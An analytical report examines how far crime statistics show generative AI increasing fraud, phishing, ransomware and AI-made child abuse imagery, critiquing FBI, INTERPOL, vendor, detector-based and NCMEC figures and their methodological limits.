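Investment fraud complaints from older people rose 79 percent, from 9,448 to 16,926, while the average loss rose only about 7 percent. Extortion complaints fell from 12,618 to 9,111, but the average loss roughly tripled, from about $2,000 to $6,000, so total losses more than doubled.

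If AI mainly lets fraudsters contact more people, one would expect the investment pattern but not the extortion pattern. However, a rising cryptocurrency market or more recruits in scam compounds could produce the same investment pattern. The complaints also cannot show whether fraudsters approached more people or succeeded more often, because either would lead to more victims.

Some of the changes are too abrupt to accept without question. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025, a seventeenfold increase in two years. Stating an age is optional. If the share of people who did so changed, or if the centre sorted complaints differently, the figure would change even if crime did not.

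### Police and survey figures outside the United States

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) puts worldwide fraud losses in 2025 at $442 billion, an estimate it took from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an anti-fraud organisation. The figure is about 21 times what victims reported to the FBI, and it covers all fraud, with or without AI.

The assessment also reports a 54 percent increase from 2024 to 2025 in fraud-related Notices and Diffusions, the alerts that police forces send one another through INTERPOL. INTERPOL presents this as a sign of better cooperation. The increase does not necessarily mean that fraud rose, since a police force that began circulating its backlog of old cases would also raise the number.

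INTERPOL reports a global surge in schemes such as fake kidnappings, in which criminals send relatives AI-generated pictures of the supposed hostage. It expects fraud to escalate significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming easier to get and fraud is easy to get into. These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people who see many cases, but none of the headline figures measures how many cases involved AI.

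Europol's 2025 assessment of serious and organised crime, based on information from national police forces, described AI as speeding up many kinds of crime but did not estimate what share of offences involved AI.

Unlike police figures, surveys include crimes that victims never reported. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated about 4.2 million fraud incidents in the year to March 2025, 31 percent more than the year before. This is better evidence of a real rise in fraud than a count of complaints would be. But the headline estimate did not separate frauds that used AI from other frauds, and respondents could seldom have said whether AI was used.

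Opinion surveys are weaker evidence of growth. INTERPOL cites a World Economic Forum finding that 77 percent of business leaders reported rising fraud in 2025. Their impressions may be accurate, but frequent news coverage of AI scams that year could also have influenced them.

### How researchers estimate the AI-written share

Another approach is to examine the messages themselves. A detector is a program trained on examples of human and AI writing, which scores new text by how closely it resembles each. It makes two kinds of error, missing some AI text and flagging some human text, and both distort the total. If a detector catches a share *d* of AI-written messages, wrongly flags a share *e* of human ones, and flags a share *f* of all messages, then the true AI-written share *a* is:

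*a* = (*f* − *e*) / (*d* − *e*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector catches 90 percent of AI messages, wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones and flags 14 percent of messages overall. The share written by AI is then about 11 percent. If the detector actually wrongly flags 10 percent of human messages, that share is only 5 percent. The same error matters less when the detector flags half of all messages, since it lowers the estimate only from 53 to 50 percent.

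The detectors' false alarm rate is hard to establish because researchers can't check how spammers wrote their emails. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University and the email-security company Barracuda estimated it by running detectors on malicious emails going back to February 2022. They assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT came out, so they counted any that the detectors flagged from that period as false alarms.

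AI had written an estimated 51 percent of spam by April 2025, but only about 14 percent of business email compromise messages. Business email compromise is rarer and more carefully targeted, and each success earns far more.

These estimates cover only email that Barracuda's products caught, so they omit messages that got past the filters, which may be better written. A detector also cannot distinguish an email that a chatbot invented from one that a fraudster wrote and a chatbot corrected. An otherwise unchanged scam might be classified as AI-written because someone translated it with AI.

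The 14 percent is far above the FBI's figure of 0.5 percent, which is the share of business email compromise complaints that mention AI. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers attempts and the second covers mostly frauds that succeeded. Still, a gap this wide suggests that victims' reports miss most AI-written text.

### Two vendor percentages and a withdrawn paper

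Articles about AI crime often state that 82 percent of phishing emails use AI. The figure comes from a March 2025 report by KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training and email security. KnowBe4 found "some use of AI" in 82.6 percent of the phishing emails it analysed from mid-September 2024 to mid-February 2025. This is a looser claim than the one in the articles, because "some use of AI" could mean that a chatbot wrote the whole message or that software varied a few words to get past a filter.

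Detecting AI-written email is also difficult. In October 2023 Egress, an email-security company that KnowBe4 later bought, warned that about 71 percent of phishing emails were too short for AI detectors to judge reliably, or at all. Detectors may have improved since. But the Columbia estimate of 51 percent for ordinary spam, from almost the same months, shows how much such figures depend on the sample and the definition.

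A second figure, a 1,265 percent rise in phishing since ChatGPT's release, comes from a 2023 report by the security company SlashNext. The company compared the number of malicious phishing emails it detected with the number in the last quarter of 2022. It counted all phishing emails, whether or not AI wrote them. Only the starting date links the increase to AI, and a security company will also find more phishing if it improves its detection or gains customers.

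*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper from MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security, reported that about 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2024 involved AI. More narrowly, the paper attributed 80.83 percent of some 2,800 incidents to "threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the groups and not the attacks. If a gang carries out 200 attacks and uses a chatbot once, to translate a ransom note, all 200 can be counted in the total.

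Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed the paper that autumn, objecting that it said well-known gangs used AI without giving evidence. MIT then took the paper down and stated on its page that a revised version would follow. The share of ransomware attacks that involve AI is unknown. The FBI's figure of 16 in 3,611 doesn't establish it, because victims can rarely tell whether their attackers used AI.

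Vendors see far more attacks than any university does, but, as Hughes and colleagues warn, they have an incentive to present small-scale experiments with AI as a major phenomenon. Vendors' percentages are weak evidence without at least a definition of what they count and an error rate.

### Abuse reports before and after ChatGPT

In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) examined whether online abuse increased after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, an approach that avoided the problem of detecting AI. They used two public databases, AbuseIPDB and Chainabuse. System administrators use AbuseIPDB to report internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and similar activity, and the data covered 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, and the data included 281,115 reports from January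 2021 to October 2023.

Their method, interrupted time series analysis, fits a straight line to the weekly counts before an event and tests whether the line jumps or bends afterwards:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × *time* + β₂ × *after* + β₃ × *time since release* + error

Here *Y* is the number of reports in a week, and *after* is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the size of the jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Both databases showed a jump:

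| | Abusive addresses per week | Cryptocurrency scams per week |
|---|---|---|
| Level the earlier trend predicted at the release (calculated) | about 4.6 million | about 950 |
| Estimated jump | 1.12 million | 722 |
| 95% interval for the jump | 0.63 to 1.61 million | 416 to 1,028 |
| Change in the trend, per week | −16,670 | +10 |

The jumps are about 24 percent for abusive addresses and 76 percent for cryptocurrency scams. The scam result is less certain than it looks because neighbouring weeks resemble each other, so they provide less information than independent weeks would. When Luu and Samuel accounted for this and for the price of Bitcoin, the interval for the jump in scam reports widened to between 58 and 1,342 a week, and the later upward trend could have been due to chance.

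After the jump of 1.12 million, the number of abusive addresses fell by an estimated 16,670 a week. The paper calls this decline trivial because the weekly figure is tiny beside the jump, but over the 48 weeks of data after the release it adds up to about 800,000, more than two thirds of the jump. The estimate is uncertain, and the true decline might be zero. Taken at face value, it suggests that most of the effect was gone within a year, while chatbots kept improving and gaining users.

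A larger problem is that the analysis shows only that the weeks after 30 November 2022 differed from the weeks before. Anything else that changed at about that time could also explain the difference. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, collapsed that month, which cost many customers money and left them angry and open to offers to recover it. The price of Bitcoin does not capture that. Both databases also count reports, so a new security product that reports addresses automatically would raise the numbers even if attacks did not change.

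The timing is also odd. A sudden jump would require offenders to have used ChatGPT on a large scale almost immediately, when most people had not yet tried it. Gradual adoption would produce a steeper trend, which is the least supported part of the result. Much of what AbuseIPDB records, such as automated scanning of websites, was also routine long before chatbots.

To help test whether ChatGPT caused the jump, researchers could look for a similar one in a type of abuse that a chatbot can hardly affect, or rerun the analysis as though ChatGPT had appeared in, say, July 2022. If the false date produced an equally large jump, the jump at the real date would be little evidence that ChatGPT had an effect. Luu and Samuel also urge caution about causality, because data of this kind often leave out other influences.

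### AI-made images of child sexual abuse

For abuse imagery, whether AI was involved is part of the offence, and trained analysts can examine the picture. But the most quoted figures have risen largely for a reason other than growth in AI-generated abuse imagery.

In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports from the public and internet companies. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, a 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025.

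Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bloomberg found that the 380,000 reports Amazon had sent by the middle of that year came from automatically comparing material it gathered for training AI models with a database of known abuse images of real victims. Amazon reported every match, and said none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

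Finding so many abuse images in training data is serious, but the images record older crimes against real children, not a wave of new synthetic pictures. The reports were also of little use to the police. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said the material came from external sources but could not give further details about where.

One company's scanning therefore accounts for about three quarters of the increase. Without it, roughly 400,000 reports remain, six times the total for 2024. Amazon set up its reporting channel in 2024, so some of that year's 67,000 may be of the same kind, in which case the underlying growth was faster than sixfold. NCMEC sorts the remaining reports as follows:

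| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user employing AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | over 133,000 |
| A user uploading a file and entering text to try to generate abuse material | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
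| A user generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, and rounding in the two large totals can explain the difference. Only the 7,000 reports in the fifth row clearly concern finished AI-made material. The third row shows attempts, some of which the company's guardrails may have stopped.

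The reporting form is the first source of confusion because it has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that companies can tick it for a known image in training data, a newly generated image or a typed request. Companies also tend to over-report because the penalties for missing something are severe.

NCMEC's own labelling is better evidence. From 2023 to 2025, its staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked just over 11,000. The staff figure combines all three years, so it gives a minimum quantity but no yearly trend. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with such material in 2024 and 2025. The offenders were often people in the child's life.

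The clearest count of growth comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts search for abuse material and have it removed. They confirmed 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The percentage increase is enormous mainly because the 2024 count was so small, and the analysts can count only what they find. But better searching alone could not plausibly explain the rise. Tools for making realistic video became widely available during that period, and offenders used them.

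### Where growth is measured, plausible or unknown

Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. The position differs a good deal from one offence to another:

| Offence | Growth in the offence | Contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|
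| AI-made child abuse videos | Well measured | Part of the definition |
| Spam and phishing | Counts depend heavily on who is counting | Large rise in AI-written text, unknown effect on losses |
| Investment and romance fraud | Well recorded among older Americans | Plausible, size unknown |
| Voice and video impersonation | No consistent series | Certain in single cases, total unknown |
| Ransomware and other hacking | Incomplete, because many victims do not report | Unknown |
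| Violent attacks | Not covered by these sources | Unknown |

If generative AI is having a large effect that crime statistics don't show, it is most likely in investment and romance fraud. Both depend on long written conversations, which chatbots make cheaper, and losses are rising quickly. Among Americans over 60, romance fraud losses grew by half in 2025, to $584 million. But the offenders include large, well-organised compounds that were expanding before chatbots worked well, so some of this growth would have happened anyway.

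The phishing data lack a success rate. To estimate whether AI improves it, researchers could run an AI-text detector over two sets of emails from the same months, one from people who lost money and one from people who ignored the message. If AI had written 70 percent of the emails that worked and 50 percent of the ignored ones, an AI-written email would be about 2.3 times as likely to succeed as one written by a person. If the shares were equal, AI would be saving fraudsters time without making each email more likely to succeed.

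Hacking statistics are poor even before AI is considered. The FBI's figure of $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025 leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims don't report an amount. With data this incomplete, it could take a year or more to tell whether AI has caused an increase.
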